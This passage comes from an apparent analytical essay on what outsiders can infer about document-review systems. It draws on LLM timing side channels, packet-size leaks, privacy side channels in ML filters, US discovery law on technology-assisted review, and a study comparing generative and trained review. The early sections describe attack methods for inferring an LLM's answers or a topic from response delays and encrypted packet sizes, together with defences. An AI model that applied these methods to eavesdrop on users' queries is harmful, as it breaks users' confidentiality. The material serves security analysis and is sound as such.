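Their most relevant experiment for a review system used questions on which a small model and a large one disagreed. They hid a number in a prompt and asked whether its first digit was a particular one. When the question was plainly worded, both models usually answered correctly, and an observer could tell from the delay whether the guessed digit was right in only 56.2 per cent of cases. They then had another language model reword the question repeatedly until the small model always answered no while the large one was nearly always correct. This raised the figure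 to 97.2 per cent. A timing leak therefore depends heavily on the input, so an observer who finds no difference in delay with one document can't rule out a leak.

The patterns also changed over time. Carlini and Nasr learned the timing of four models on one day and repeated the attack for a month. It kept working on two Claude models, gradually became less accurate on GPT-4 Turbo and suddenly dropped to chance on GPT-3.5. They suspect that OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-3.5. Someone measuring a review product's delays over several weeks would also run the risk that the system changes during that time.

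McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, asked each of 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, mixed these questions with more than 11,000 unrelated ones, and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds, and put random guessing at 50 per cent. For the most exposed model, Mistral Large, packet sizes alone gave 100 per cent, while timing alone gave at most 64 per cent. Across all 28 models, the best results from timing alone ranged from about 58 to 85 per cent. Most of the leak in the worst cases therefore came from packet sizes, which would be much less informative in a product that returns only yes or no.

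McDonald and Bar Or also summarise an earlier attack that is closer to document review. A model that classifies text may write more tokens for one class than for another, so someone who measures the total response time can infer which class it chose. If a review product writes a paragraph to justify each document it marks relevant and a single line for the others, an eavesdropper could infer its decisions from the response times. To find the threshold, they would still need to know the documents' scores or be able to vary the documents.

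Operators can hide differences in response time by making every response equally slow. Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a constant rate, with empty messages when none is ready. Sending one token every 80 milliseconds added less than 10 per cent to the traffic and between 4 and 13 milliseconds per token. A review product could similarly hold every decision until the slow model would have finished. In the two-delay example, clear documents would take an extra 0.6 seconds. But if a person takes a day to review the doubtful documents, every document would have to wait a day.

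Adding randomness takes fewer resources but is less effective. In separate tests on two versions of GPT-4o mini, McDonald and Bar Or found that adding random text to each packet lowered their attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, and that inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3. The fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted random padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, but padding mainly disguises packet sizes, so it does little to hide a delay caused by a slower second model.

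### Filters that reveal other people's documents

A filter's ordinary decisions can be a side channel if they depend on documents that the observer has never seen. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues found several examples that don't require measuring response times in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They did not measure the threshold of a review product, and neither did Carlini and Nasr or McDonald and Bar Or.

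GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked output resembling its training data. Debenedetti and colleagues asked it to complete code that programmers had added to a public project on different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the code added after October 2021, so that code was probably not in its training data. They concluded that GitHub had last collected the data around that time.

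Another filter rejected queries that were too similar to earlier ones from any user, to stop attackers from spreading their probes over several accounts. Anyone could therefore submit an image and learn from a rejection that another user had already submitted it. In a simulation with 1,000 images that users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't, Debenedetti and colleagues correctly identified whether each image had been submitted. A mail or review provider that pools its customers' documents to detect probing could create the same problem. An observer looking for the threshold might also mistake one of these rejections for a low or high score.

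Debenedetti and colleagues come closest to inferring a threshold when they discuss software that removes near-duplicates from training data. The software gives each pair of items a similarity score and treats them as duplicates if the score reaches a threshold α. Someone who can add items to the data, and later test which ones the model learned from, could add pairs with different similarities and see which survived. Debenedetti and colleagues say that this would recover α if a developer used the same process repeatedly, but they did not test it.

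They also explain why an attacker often wouldn't need the exact value of α. The attacker can assume that α is at least 0.8, because a lower threshold would delete too many items that aren't duplicates. One of their attacks, which finds out whether a particular item was in the training data, then needs only a guess that is at least α and whose square is less than α. A guess of 0.92 would work for any α from about 0.85 to 0.92.

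## What the opposing party can infer about document review in litigation

The opposing party in a lawsuit has to work from what the other side's review releases and from documents it already holds. It can't send test documents through the review, as a spammer can send test emails through a filter.

### A search run by the opponent

In a US civil case, each side can require the other to hand over documents before trial, a process called discovery. In federal courts, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern it. The requesting party sends requests for production, and the producing party searches its own files for responsive documents. The requests must concern a claim or defence in the case, and the effort must be proportional to what is at stake. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, describe the producing party as an agent for its opponent with weak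 incentives to search well. The producing party knows more than anyone else about the files and the search, and if the search misses a damaging document, only the requesting party suffers.

The producing party also chooses the method. In *Hyles v. City of New York*, Magistrate Judge Peck (2016) gave "a decisive 'NO'" to the question of whether a court could force the city to use TAR instead of keyword searches, as the plaintiff wanted.

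The main safeguard is Rule 26(g), which requires counsel for the producing party to sign a certification that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the production is complete and correct. Courts do not read this as requiring every responsive document, and the rule sets no minimum recall. Parties commonly agree on 70 to 80 per cent. A lawful production can therefore omit a quarter of the responsive documents, and the requesting party wants to know whether it omits more than that and whether the omitted documents include important ones. The cutoff interests the requesting party mainly as a possible cause of these omissions.

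### Cutoffs and stopping points

A typical review starts with files from custodians, the people whose mailboxes and folders are likely to matter. The producing party often narrows these files with search terms. Lawyers then code a first batch, called the seed set, and the software learns from it how to rank the rest.

In simple active learning, the software selects further batches for the lawyers to code, often the documents with the least certain predictions, until the model reaches an agreed level of performance. The model then scores the whole collection, and lawyers review the documents that reach the cutoff. Guha and colleagues give the example of a party that produces everything with a score above 80 per cent. This is again the rule s(x) ≥ t, with one model and one threshold for every document.

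In continuous active learning, the model keeps changing throughout the review. Lawyers read the highest-ranked documents, then the software retrains on their coding and ranks the rest again. They repeat this until few responsive documents appear. Suppose five successive batches of 1,000 documents contain 620, 410, 180, 40 and 12 responsive ones, and the lawyers stop there. The lowest score in the fifth batch is not a cutoff for the whole review, because each batch was chosen by a different version of the model. A document that nobody read may have scored 0.6 in the second round and 0.1 in the fifth, while the lawyers read another that scored 0.3 in the fifth. There may therefore be no single threshold that separates the documents they read from those they didn't. An observer can at best learn how often the review was still finding responsive documents when it ended, which here was one for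 every 83 read.

Requesting parties dislike stopping points that are not defined in advance. In the insulin pricing litigation, the defendant Express Scripts proposed continuous active learning and wanted flexibility in training and validating the model. According to the litigation-software company Exterro, the plaintiffs objected that the proposal had no defined stopping rule or preset validation metrics. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) adds that the parties also disagreed about the recall target and which validation documents the plaintiffs would see.

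Some court orders state the rule. In the litigation over 3M's combat earplugs, a TAR protocol, now in a public collection kept by Guha and colleagues, required lawyers to review every document that scored above 56 out of 100. The plaintiffs didn't have to infer the cutoff, but they couldn't tell from it what the documents below the cutoff contained. The protocol therefore also required a sample of 1,750 documents to check whether the review had stopped at a suitable point. In the litigation over the blood-pressure drug valsartan, the stopping criteria included reviewing at least 15 per cent of the documents and reaching an estimated recall of at least 80 per cent.

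### What the requesting party has to work with

The requesting party sees the produced documents, which have passed review by both the software and the lawyers. It usually knows the terms of the protocol and receives some validation figures. By agreement or court order, it sometimes also gets a sample of documents that the other side coded as non-responsive.

The opposing party can't tell from the produced documents how much is missing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that relevance labels from the selected documents alone cannot support any useful limit on what the selection missed. Two archives could yield the same production even if one has no responsive documents among its discards and the other has thousands, so somebody has to look at the discards to find out how much was missed.

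The requesting party's closest equivalent to a probe is a document it already has, such as an e-mail the other side sent to its staff or a letter, signed by both companies, that a third party handed over. If the document is responsive, the producing party's copy should appear in the production, and its absence is evidence of a gap. But the requesting party can't alter the document and test the system again.

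### Ten responsive documents in a sample of 2,000

An elusion test estimates the share of discarded documents that are responsive. Suppose a party has produced 45,000 responsive documents and discarded 1,000,000. Its lawyers read a random sample of 2,000 discards and find 10 responsive ones. Then

missed ≈ 1,000,000 × 10 / 2,000 = 5,000,

recall ≈ 45,000 / (45,000 + 5,000) = 90 per cent.

Ten is a small count, so the estimate is rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the elusion rate is about 0.24 to 0.92 per cent, which means between 2,400 and 9,200 missed documents and recall between 83 and 95 per cent.

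The elusion rate is hard to interpret without the size of the production. If the party had produced only 5,000 responsive documents, the same sample would imply a recall of 50 per cent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point with a collection in which 1 per cent of the documents are relevant. If an audit certifies that missed relevant documents make up at most 0.5 per cent of that collection, it guarantees only that recall is at least 50 per cent.

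They also show that an audit able to rule out m or more missed documents among N₀ discards must inspect on the order of N₀/m discards, even when it finds none that were missed. This holds for any audit design, including one that adapts as it goes and labels every selected document. With a simple random sample and 95 per cent confidence, the number is about 3N₀/m. For a million discards, ruling out 5,000 or more missed documents takes a sample of about 600 with no missed documents in it. Because a single document can decide a case, even 50 missed documents could matter, and ruling out that many takes a sample of nearly 60,000.

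A sample of discarded documents gives an estimate of how many responsive ones were missed, and a targeted search can find some of them. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), the producing party sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found two responsive ones. According to a case summary by the law firm Sidley, its opponent then asked it to run one more query on the discards, which returned 28 documents that the producing party deemed relevant. The two results don't conflict, because at the sample's rate a pool of about 34,000 discards would contain 28 responsive documents.

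An elusion test also misses responsive documents that the software selected but a reviewer wrongly coded as non-responsive, if the sample comes only from documents that the software discarded. If reviewers had wrongly removed 6,250 responsive documents in the example, the true recall would be 45,000 out of 56,250, or 80 per cent, but the test would still give 90 per cent. The insulin plaintiffs complained that Express Scripts would sample only the discards instead of the whole collection.

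### Forty-eight of sixty known documents

Suppose the requesting party holds copies of 60 responsive documents that the other side should also have, and finds 48 of them in the production. That is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 88 per cent. This check needs no cooperation from the producing party, and it covers losses at every stage, including those caused by reviewers' mistakes.

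The interval is valid only if the 60 documents are a random sample of all responsive documents, which they probably aren't. E-mails sent to an outsider tend to be more formal than internal ones and more likely to name the other company, so software may find them more easily. A requesting party most wants to see internal messages, but those are the ones it is least likely to hold. The 60 documents may also not be independent of one another. If eight of the 12 missing documents belong to one e-mail thread, a single decision may have removed all eight.

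Neither the elusion test nor the known-document check identifies the cutoff. Different cutoffs on different scales can select the same documents, as with the rescaled scores described earlier. Lawyers using continuous active learning might also have read those same documents without any fixed cutoff. The discards, the sample and the estimated recall would be identical in every case.

The 12 missing documents may have scored below the cutoff, but the search terms may also have excluded them before the software scored them, a reviewer may have miscoded them, a lawyer may have withheld them as privileged, or the company may have deleted them years ago. Even with a very low cutoff, 12 documents would be missing if all the errors were human.

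If the producing party disclosed the scores of the 60 documents and human error played no part, the requesting party would be in the position of the passive observer who sees scores and decisions. If the scores were uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the expected gap between the scores on either side of the cutoff would be 2/61, or about 0.03. But a producing party willing to disclose the scores could just as easily disclose the cutoff.

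### Recall figures that hide a gap

A requesting party that relies only on an overall recall figure may miss low recall for an important type of document. Guha and colleagues give an example with 800 responsive technical reports and 200 responsive e-mails. The software finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the e-mails, so overall recall is 75 per cent, which most protocols would accept. But recall is 87.5 per cent for the reports and only 25 per cent for the e-mails, where people are more likely to have written candidly.

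Epic Games raised this problem in its antitrust case against Apple. Apple had produced about 3.8 million documents, of which 2.2 million were versions of one automatically generated e-mail about changes to iTunes content. Epic argued that Apple could exceed 75 per cent recall overall while finding only 57 per cent of the other responsive documents. Both figures hold if all the produced documents are responsive and Apple found every iTunes e-mail. The other 1.6 million would then be 57 per cent of about 2.8 million, and overall recall would be 3.8 million out of 5 million, or 76 per cent. The final order excluded such bulk documents from the validation if they made up more than 2 per cent of the set.

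Precision figures can mislead too. In litigation over domestic air fares, validation estimated recall at 85 per cent and precision at 58 per cent, but only 16.7 per cent of the 3.5 million documents the plaintiffs received were responsive. The plaintiffs could discover this by reading those documents, but they had no such check on documents they never received.

The choice of stopping point can have the same effect as a misleading average, because the last responsive documents to appear may differ in kind from the first. Guha and colleagues simulated a system that started from one responsive e-mail and had to find the only other responsive document, a set of meeting notes, among 1,329 non-responsive messages. The system confidently misclassified the notes until about the 400th round of labelling, so a reviewer who stopped earlier would have missed them. They present this single small simulation,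 which used a simple model, only as an illustration. Continuous active learning is less exposed to some errors of this kind because lawyers read every document before it counts as responsive and do not rely on the model for the final labels, but this makes the stopping point more important.

### Abuse and the threat of sanctions

A producing party could deliberately exploit these weaknesses. Guha and colleagues examined six points in the process where this might happen and concluded that abuse is possible but preventable, for three reasons. First, much of the abuse would require intent or negligence, which courts already punish. Second, attempts to hide documents often only partly succeed, because the requesting party can still find them through further searches or by questioning witnesses under oath. Third, the requesting party can negotiate a protocol that blocks the easiest methods, such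 as by requiring random seed documents and recall figures for separate groups of documents.

Sanctions depend on what the producing party did and why. Courts have sanctioned lawyers under Rule 26(g) for failing to supervise a search, or for overlooking a database they should have known about. Rule 37 covers intentional destruction, such as deleting thousands of e-mails to keep them from an opponent. Professional conduct rules also forbid lawyers to conceal evidence unlawfully. But Guha and colleagues put many doubtful choices in a grey area they call gamesmanship, which is often intentional but not sanctionable. Stopping a review early without meaning to hide particular documents, or reporting only an overall recall figure, can fall into this area. So even if a requesting party could prove that the cutoff was high, that would not prove misconduct.

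The argument from deterrence is weaker than the other two, because the threat of sanctions works only if somebody is likely to notice the abuse. Guha and colleagues say that sanctions remain rare, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure compliance, and that some technical choices would be very hard to challenge as bad faith. They also found too little data to say how often parties abuse TAR. Abuse is therefore preventable in the sense that a well-resourced opponent with a good protocol could prevent it. Less wealthy plaintiffs may have to borrow a protocol from an earlier case.

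### Better figures or more documents

Guha and colleagues would rather improve the figures than disclose the whole process. They want recall reported for each cluster of similar documents, along with a measure of how evenly the training covered those clusters. They think the drawbacks of full transparency now outweigh its benefits. Lawyers for producing parties complain of long negotiations, and Judge Peck warned in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review could discourage its use. Non-responsive documents may also contain embarrassing or confidential material unrelated to the case.

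Guha and colleagues prefer a separate recall figure for each cluster, but this requires a much larger sample. If one document in a hundred is relevant, Yang and colleagues' estimate implies a random sample of 38,500 documents for one recall figure and 385,000 for separate figures on ten equally common clusters. Guha and colleagues accept that separate figures may not be feasible where responsive documents are rare.

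Others want the requesting party to see more of the process. The legal scholar Seth Endo, whom Guha and colleagues cite, argues that predictive coding can reduce the parties' participation in discovery and encourage gamesmanship. Some commentators would compel producing parties to share the information used to train the software. In 2012, Judge Cote gave the plaintiffs in one case full access to the seed set, including non-responsive documents but not privileged ones. The Department of Justice's Antitrust Division has model agreements that let it review non-responsive documents when companies use TAR.

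The case for disclosure rests on the fact that the producing party's own reviewers decide what counts as responsive, a problem no calculation can fix. In the earlier sample of 2,000 discards, they found 10 responsive documents. If the requesting party read the same sample and reasonably counted 30, the estimate of missed documents would rise from 5,000 to 15,000 and recall would fall from 90 to 75 per cent. A reviewer who reads the requests too narrowly will train the software badly and then overestimate its recall. The same problem arises when a language model follows written instructions instead of learning from examples.

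The two positions are fairly close. Guha and colleagues also want producing parties to disclose the software's vocabulary and how they prepared the documents, or to let an independent auditor examine the system under a duty of confidentiality. The requesting party needs only a modest sample of the non-responsive documents, not the whole seed set, to check how the other side reads its requests. One proposal, the critical points protocol, is designed to keep the number disclosed as small as possible.

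Protective orders can reduce the harm from such a sample. Under Rule 26(c), a court can restrict who sees disclosed material and how they use it, for example by limiting access to the opposing side's lawyers and experts. Exterro describes a court-imposed protocol that required the return or destruction of irrelevant documents. Producing parties also use Rule 26(c) to defend their choice of method. In the diisocyanates antitrust litigation, several defendants sought a protective order that would let them use their own search terms and TAR methods, and the special master rejected the plaintiffs' proposed methodology.

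### The cutoff that Winfield's plaintiffs asked for

Three plaintiffs asked a court for the information that the samples and known documents can't supply. They were African-American New Yorkers challenging a city policy that reserved half the apartments in certain affordable housing lotteries for local residents. The City had reviewed over 100,000 documents, partly with TAR, at a cost of more than $350,000. The plaintiffs suspected that the City's reviewers had coded too many documents as non-responsive and so had trained the software badly.

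In *Winfield et al v. City Of New York* (Magistrate Judge Parker, 2017), the plaintiffs asked for the cutoff and for the number of documents deemed responsive and non-responsive at each rank. They also asked for random samples of the documents that ranked above the cutoff but were then rejected by lawyers, and of the documents that ranked just below it.

Those samples would have been more useful than the cutoff. Documents above the cutoff that lawyers had rejected would have shown how the City interpreted the requests, and documents just below it would have shown whether the City had stopped too soon. If 60 out of 200 were responsive, the City could have found about one more responsive document for every three it read, and a court might well have told it to continue. If only two were responsive, the City would have had to read about 100 documents to find each one. The plaintiffs could have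 judged whether the City stopped too soon without knowing whether the cutoff was 40 or 70.

Part of their evidence came from a production error. When the City withheld an attachment to a responsive e-mail as non-responsive, it produced a blank placeholder instead. The error left the text of five such attachments readable, and Judge Parker found them at least arguably responsive. Another 15 documents came from a sample of 80 that the City had first withheld as privileged. The City dropped the privilege claim for these 15 but then called them non-responsive, and the judge found nearly all of them responsive to some degree.

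She did not think that 20 documents out of 100,000 cast doubt on the whole TAR process, especially as only five had been wrong in the initial review. That comparison favours the City, because the plaintiffs could not see most of the errors it might have made. The other 15 were nearly a fifth of the 80 documents sampled. But the City's reviewers had originally coded them correctly, so they are weak evidence of how the City trained the software, and documents withheld as privileged don't represent the rest of the collection.

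Judge Parker also had information that the plaintiffs lacked. She had ordered the City to describe its process to her privately (in camera), and learned that it had used a seed set of over 7,200 documents, five full training rounds and a validation process. She found no gross negligence. In her view, courts should not allow discovery about a party's review process without good cause, such as gross negligence or a failure to produce specific relevant documents known to exist.

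The judge still thought the plaintiffs had shown enough to justify samples of non-responsive documents. CloudNine's *Court Disagrees with Plaintiff's Contentions that Defendant's TAR Process is Defective* reports that she ordered the City to hand over the disputed documents and a random sample of 300 others that it had deemed non-responsive. She refused the request for information about the City's TAR process, so the plaintiffs did not get the cutoff.

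A sample of 300 can reveal a badly run review, but it is too small to measure the elusion rate of a good one precisely. At the rate of 0.5 per cent in the earlier example, it would contain one or two responsive documents on average, and none about 22 per cent of the time. If 30 of the 300 were responsive, the City would have had to explain why its review missed so many. Some lawyers who represent producing parties thought even this order went too far. Troutman's *Retaining Control Over Use of Technology-Assisted Review* cites it as an example of courts inserting themselves into discovery "under the guise of transparency".

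### What courts have ordered since 2024

Judge Parker's exception for documents known to exist gives the known-document check a legal use as well as a statistical one. *Discovery Deficiencies Lead to Search Term Disclosure* (Boehning and Toal, 2025) discusses an employment-related case in which the court said that suspicion of missing documents doesn't ordinarily justify an order to disclose search terms, but that specific evidence can. A party that can name twelve missing documents may therefore be more likely to obtain such an order than one that can only offer an estimated recall of 80 per cent.

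Other courts have required disclosure at the outset. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the defendants argued that a requesting party has no initial right to examine how the other side made its production. The judge still found disclosure of search terms "appropriate and reasonable", according to Sidley. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026) describes an order by Judge Bates that required transparency about the use of TAR, a validation process, and hit reports, which show how many documents each search term finds. Search terms and hit reports help explain why a document never reached the software, but they don't show how the software scored the documents it received.

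Courts have been less willing to order checks on documents that a party has already coded as responsive. EDRM's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (2026) reports a ruling that rejected such a check. The court read Rule 26(g) as requiring counsel to confirm that the false-negative rate, the share of responsive documents missed, "falls within acceptable limits". That reading makes recall central to what counsel certifies, although the requesting party would still want to know how many of the documents counted as responsive really are. If only 30,000 of the 45,000 documents produced in the earlier example were responsive, recall would be 86 per cent instead of 90. The requesting party can check how many are responsive by sampling what it received.

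eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for the recall target in Uber's TAR protocol to be raised from 75 to 85 per cent in its case against the company. The FTC also asked for a random sample of the training documents that Uber had marked non-responsive. For every 100,000 responsive documents, the higher target would have meant finding another 10,000. Judge Hixson refused to change the target, saying that doing so 11 days before the production deadline was neither practical nor feasible, so his decision does not settle which target was right.

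He found that the request for the sample "has merit", noting that parties who use TAR sometimes exchange training sets so that each can see what the other calls responsive. Such a sample would let the FTC check whether Uber's reviewers had read the FTC's requests too narrowly. It would not help the FTC find a cutoff, because people had labelled those documents and the labels did not depend on any score.

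## Generative and trained review compared on opioid-industry documents

When a responsive document is missing from a production, the opposing party usually can't tell whether the software or a lawyer left it out. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave LLP published a study in which lawyers and software judged the same documents, so readers can estimate how often each is responsible. Redgrave then shared the data with outside researchers, who reached different conclusions from it.

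### Two reviews of 45,004 documents

The documents came from the litigation files of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. The files include e-mails between sales representatives and physicians, sales training materials and advertisements, according to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Mallinckrodt Litigation Documents*. Redgrave chose a difficult test of responsiveness. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document had to contain evidence of compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal requirements, and that mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

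For one review, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR for Review, Relativity's generative tool. According to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, the tool's language model assesses each document separately and learns nothing from earlier ones. The other review used Relativity Active Learning (RAL), which learns from lawyers' coding. A first-pass team of 24 lawyers coded 34,409 documents in the order RAL set. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) says the team, which Cimplifi supplied, didn't know it was part of a study. Reviewers later coded the other 10,595 documents, so every document in the set has a human decision.

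To compare the two reviews, an expert coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's output and found 73 responsive. The table gives the results against the expert's coding, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | aiR | RAL with first-pass lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4) |
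| Hours of attorney or reviewer time | 18 | 1,123 |

These percentages imply that aiR selected 224 documents in the sample, 64 of them responsive, while RAL and the lawyers selected 120, of which 47 were responsive.

### The effect of human filtering

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and Pickens, 2026) objects that this comparison treats the two tools differently. A document selected by RAL counted as found only if a first-pass lawyer also called it responsive, whereas any document selected by aiR counted as found. Since the lawyers had coded every document, the researchers could apply the same human decisions to aiR's selections, or ignore those decisions for both tools.

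| Tool | Recall without human filtering | Recall with human filtering | Share of missing documents that lawyers had rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% | 70% |
| RAL | 97.2% | 64% | 92% |

The last column follows from the other two. With filtering, for example, aiR misses 40.5 per cent of the responsive documents. The software failed to select about 12 per cent, and the lawyers rejected another 28 per cent. For each tool, the lawyers rejected about a third of the responsive documents it had selected.

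With filtering, RAL leads by about three documents out of 73, which could easily be chance. Without filtering, its lead is larger, but RAL had given the lawyers 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to review, and a random selection of that size would have found 76 per cent of the responsive ones. Only about 9 per cent of RAL's unfiltered selection was responsive, a third of aiR's precision. Cormack and colleagues accept that an unfiltered RAL review would probably be disproportionate, and that aiR does better than RAL at some selection sizes. Their reanalysis shows that the lawyers' decisions account for RAL's low recall in the original study, but not that RAL is the better classifier.

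The original comparison is still useful to a client choosing between the two workflows exactly as Redgrave ran them. But Keeling also says that because aiR selects more documents, more "would be routed for potential human review". If aiR selected the same share of the whole set as it did of the sample, it would select about 10,000 documents. Reading them at the first-pass team's pace would take roughly 250 to 330 hours, which would reduce the time saved from 98 per cent to about 70 to 75 per cent. If the readers judged the documents as the first-pass team did, recall would also drop to 59.5 per cent.

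### Who gains from which result

Redgrave describes its study as independent, but Keeling, the firm's co-managing partner, wrote his account for Relativity's website. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* offers the study as a download with the promise of a "98% Reduction in Review Hours". Cimplifi calls itself a neutral participant but sells aiR to its clients. In October 2025, Austin, who writes eDiscovery Today, announced Cimplifi's unlimited pricing for aiR.

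The critics have a stake too. Cormack and Grossman were promoting continuous active learning in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015), more than a decade before the Redgrave study, and in the reanalysis the method beat both Relativity tools when lawyers filtered the results. Their *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification* (2016) presents S-CAL, a version that needs only a fixed amount of training. S-CAL roughly matched aiR after training on 2,000 of the first-pass lawyers' decisions. Grossman and Cormack had also already expressed doubts about generative review, arguing with Baron in *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes* (2024) that nobody could establish its effectiveness without reproducible protocols and benchmark tests.

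Keeling had already disagreed with Grossman and Cormack about human filtering. In 2020, he and his co-authors published an article maintaining that attorney review significantly improves a production made with predictive coding. Grossman and Cormack answered that manual screening raises precision at the expense of recall. *Humans Against the Machines*, by Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, later defended the article's position. The Redgrave data fit Grossman and Cormack's answer well, since the lawyers raised RAL's precision from about 9 to 39 per cent but cut its recall from 97 to 64 per cent.

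As of early October 2026, Redgrave and Relativity do not appear to have replied publicly to the reanalysis. The original paper anticipated part of the objection. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the paper attributes the 64 per cent to this particular team and set-up, not to active learning in general.

### Two usable cutoffs

Neither Redgrave nor its critics asked what an outsider could infer about the tools' thresholds, so the rest of this analysis is reasoning from their data. It starts with the fact that aiR has few settings.

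RAL ranks documents, so a review can stop after any of the 45,004. aiR users can set the cutoff only at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation in Review Center* gives 2 (borderline relevant) as the default and says that most users choose 2 or 3. Cormack and colleagues likewise found only two viable settings in the Redgrave data. The strict one selects documents that aiR called responsive or highly responsive. The liberal one adds the marginal category and the files that produced errors, and aiR reached 88 per cent recall only with this setting.

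An observer who knows that the other side used aiR may therefore only need to work out whether the operator chose the liberal or the strict setting, and the operator's aim suggests an answer. Cormack and colleagues measured each setting's agreement with the expert as J, the number of documents that both called responsive divided by the number that at least one did. J was 0.275 for the liberal setting and 0.421 for the strict one, which gives an F1, calculated as 2J/(1 + J), of 0.43 and 0.59. An operator who wanted the best F1 on these documents would have chosen the strict setting, and one who cared most about recall would have chosen the liberal one. Relativity recalculates recall and precision from a human-coded sample whenever the user moves the cutoff, so an operator can at least compare the few settings available, although the critics complain that aiR gives no principled way to choose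 between them.

Even this small choice can be hard to identify. The liberal setting includes files that produced errors, so it isn't a simple rule of the form s(x) ≥ t, and an observer who finds an unreadable file in a production can't conclude that the cutoff was low. Separate cutoffs for separate issues add to the difficulty. In the ten-prompt matter that Relativity describes, two likely cutoffs for each prompt would give 1,024 possible combinations.

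The instructions give the operator much finer control than the cutoff does. Relativity advises users to test the instructions on documents that people have already coded, and to revise them until the predictions agree with the human decisions. A lawyer who thinks aiR is selecting too many sales presentations can narrow the definition of responsiveness and leave the cutoff at 2. An observer who knows the cutoff is 2 would therefore still not know which documents the operator told aiR to treat as borderline.

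### When a missing document counts as evidence

Suppose an observer has three documents they know would score 2. If any of them appears in the production, the cutoff was 2 or lower. If none appears, the cutoff may have been 3, or lawyers may have removed all three.

The Redgrave data give a rough idea of how often lawyers do that. Cormack and colleagues report that the first-pass team rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert called responsive. One missing document is therefore weak evidence about the model, because lawyers would reject about one in three even if the software selected everything. If the lawyers' judgments were independent, the chance that they would reject all three documents is

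0.34³ ≈ 0.04.

With a cutoff of 3, all three would certainly be missing, so their absence would be about 25 times as likely as with a cutoff of 2. But lawyers probably reject borderline documents more often than clear ones. If they rejected 60 per cent of borderline documents, all three would be missing 22 per cent of the time even with a cutoff of 2, and their absence would be less than five times as likely with a cutoff of 3.

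The 4 per cent also applies only to an observer who checked exactly three documents. If the observer had checked ten, lawyers' rejections alone would leave three or more missing 72 per cent of the time. In the earlier example of a party that held 60 known documents and couldn't find 12 of them, a team like Redgrave's would have rejected about 20.

Judgments on similar documents are rarely independent. If the three missing documents are regional versions of one sales training presentation, a lawyer who decides that training material doesn't bear on compliance excludes all three with one decision. In the extreme case, where the lawyers always reject some kinds of document and always accept the others, three of the same kind would be missing together 34 per cent of the time. A milder pattern still matters. If the lawyers reject half of the kinds 10 per cent of the time and the other half 58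 per cent of the time, the average is again 34 per cent, but three documents of one kind are all missing about 10 per cent of the time. Three missing documents from different authors, on different subjects and read by different lawyers, are therefore better evidence than three versions of the same presentation.

Software that learns from lawyers can also spread their mistakes. Cameron points out that when a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, RAL learned from that rejection, which could lower the ranking of similar documents. This probably reduced recall only slightly in the Redgrave study, because the lawyers read so far down the ranking that they still saw 97 per cent of the responsive documents. In a review that stopped earlier, the same mistake could leave many similar documents unread. Cameron adds that the team estimated recall at 100 per cent in its quality check, which used a sample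 of the documents it had set aside. An opposing party that received only that figure would have had no reason to suspect the lawyers of error.

A document that seems to be missing may also not be responsive. After the blind review, Redgrave showed its expert the reasoning aiR gave for 151 documents that he had coded as non-responsive but aiR had selected. He changed ten of them to responsive, which Keeling presents as a benefit of the tool. Cameron replies that nobody checked whether aiR's reasoning was right or merely persuasive, or tried to talk the expert out of a document he had called responsive.

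Such disagreement is common. The overlap between the expert and the first-pass lawyers was 0.322. In earlier studies that Cormack and colleagues cite, overlap ranged from 0.158 to 0.350 between different professional reviewers, and from 0.602 to 0.806 when one expert judged the same documents twice. The lawyers called more documents responsive than the expert did, and he rejected 61 per cent of the documents they called responsive.

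### One matter and confidential instructions

The 34 per cent figure comes from one team's decisions on 73 documents in a single case. A team with a simpler test of responsiveness, or with more training, might reject far fewer. The software would then account for a larger share of the missing documents, and each one would be stronger evidence of where the cutoff lies.

The documents may also be unusual. Redgrave's set was a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million, and Cormack and colleagues note that the heavy press coverage of the opioid litigation may limit how far the results apply to less publicised cases. A language model may have learned about the companies and the allegations during its training, which it couldn't do for an obscure contract dispute. The two sides also disagree about what to expect from other collections. Keeling says precision tends to be lower when responsive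 documents are rare, as they were here at 7 per cent, but the critics point to a 2009 public evaluation in which the trained systems reached a precision of 67 to 88 per cent even though typically only 0.6 per cent of the documents were relevant.

Redgrave has kept its instructions to aiR, and how it developed them, confidential. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the review with different wording to see how many documents would cross the cutoff. They also can't tell whether aiR left out nine of the expert's 73 documents because the model misclassified them or because the instructions defined responsiveness more narrowly than the expert did.

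## How much a proof of complete production must reveal

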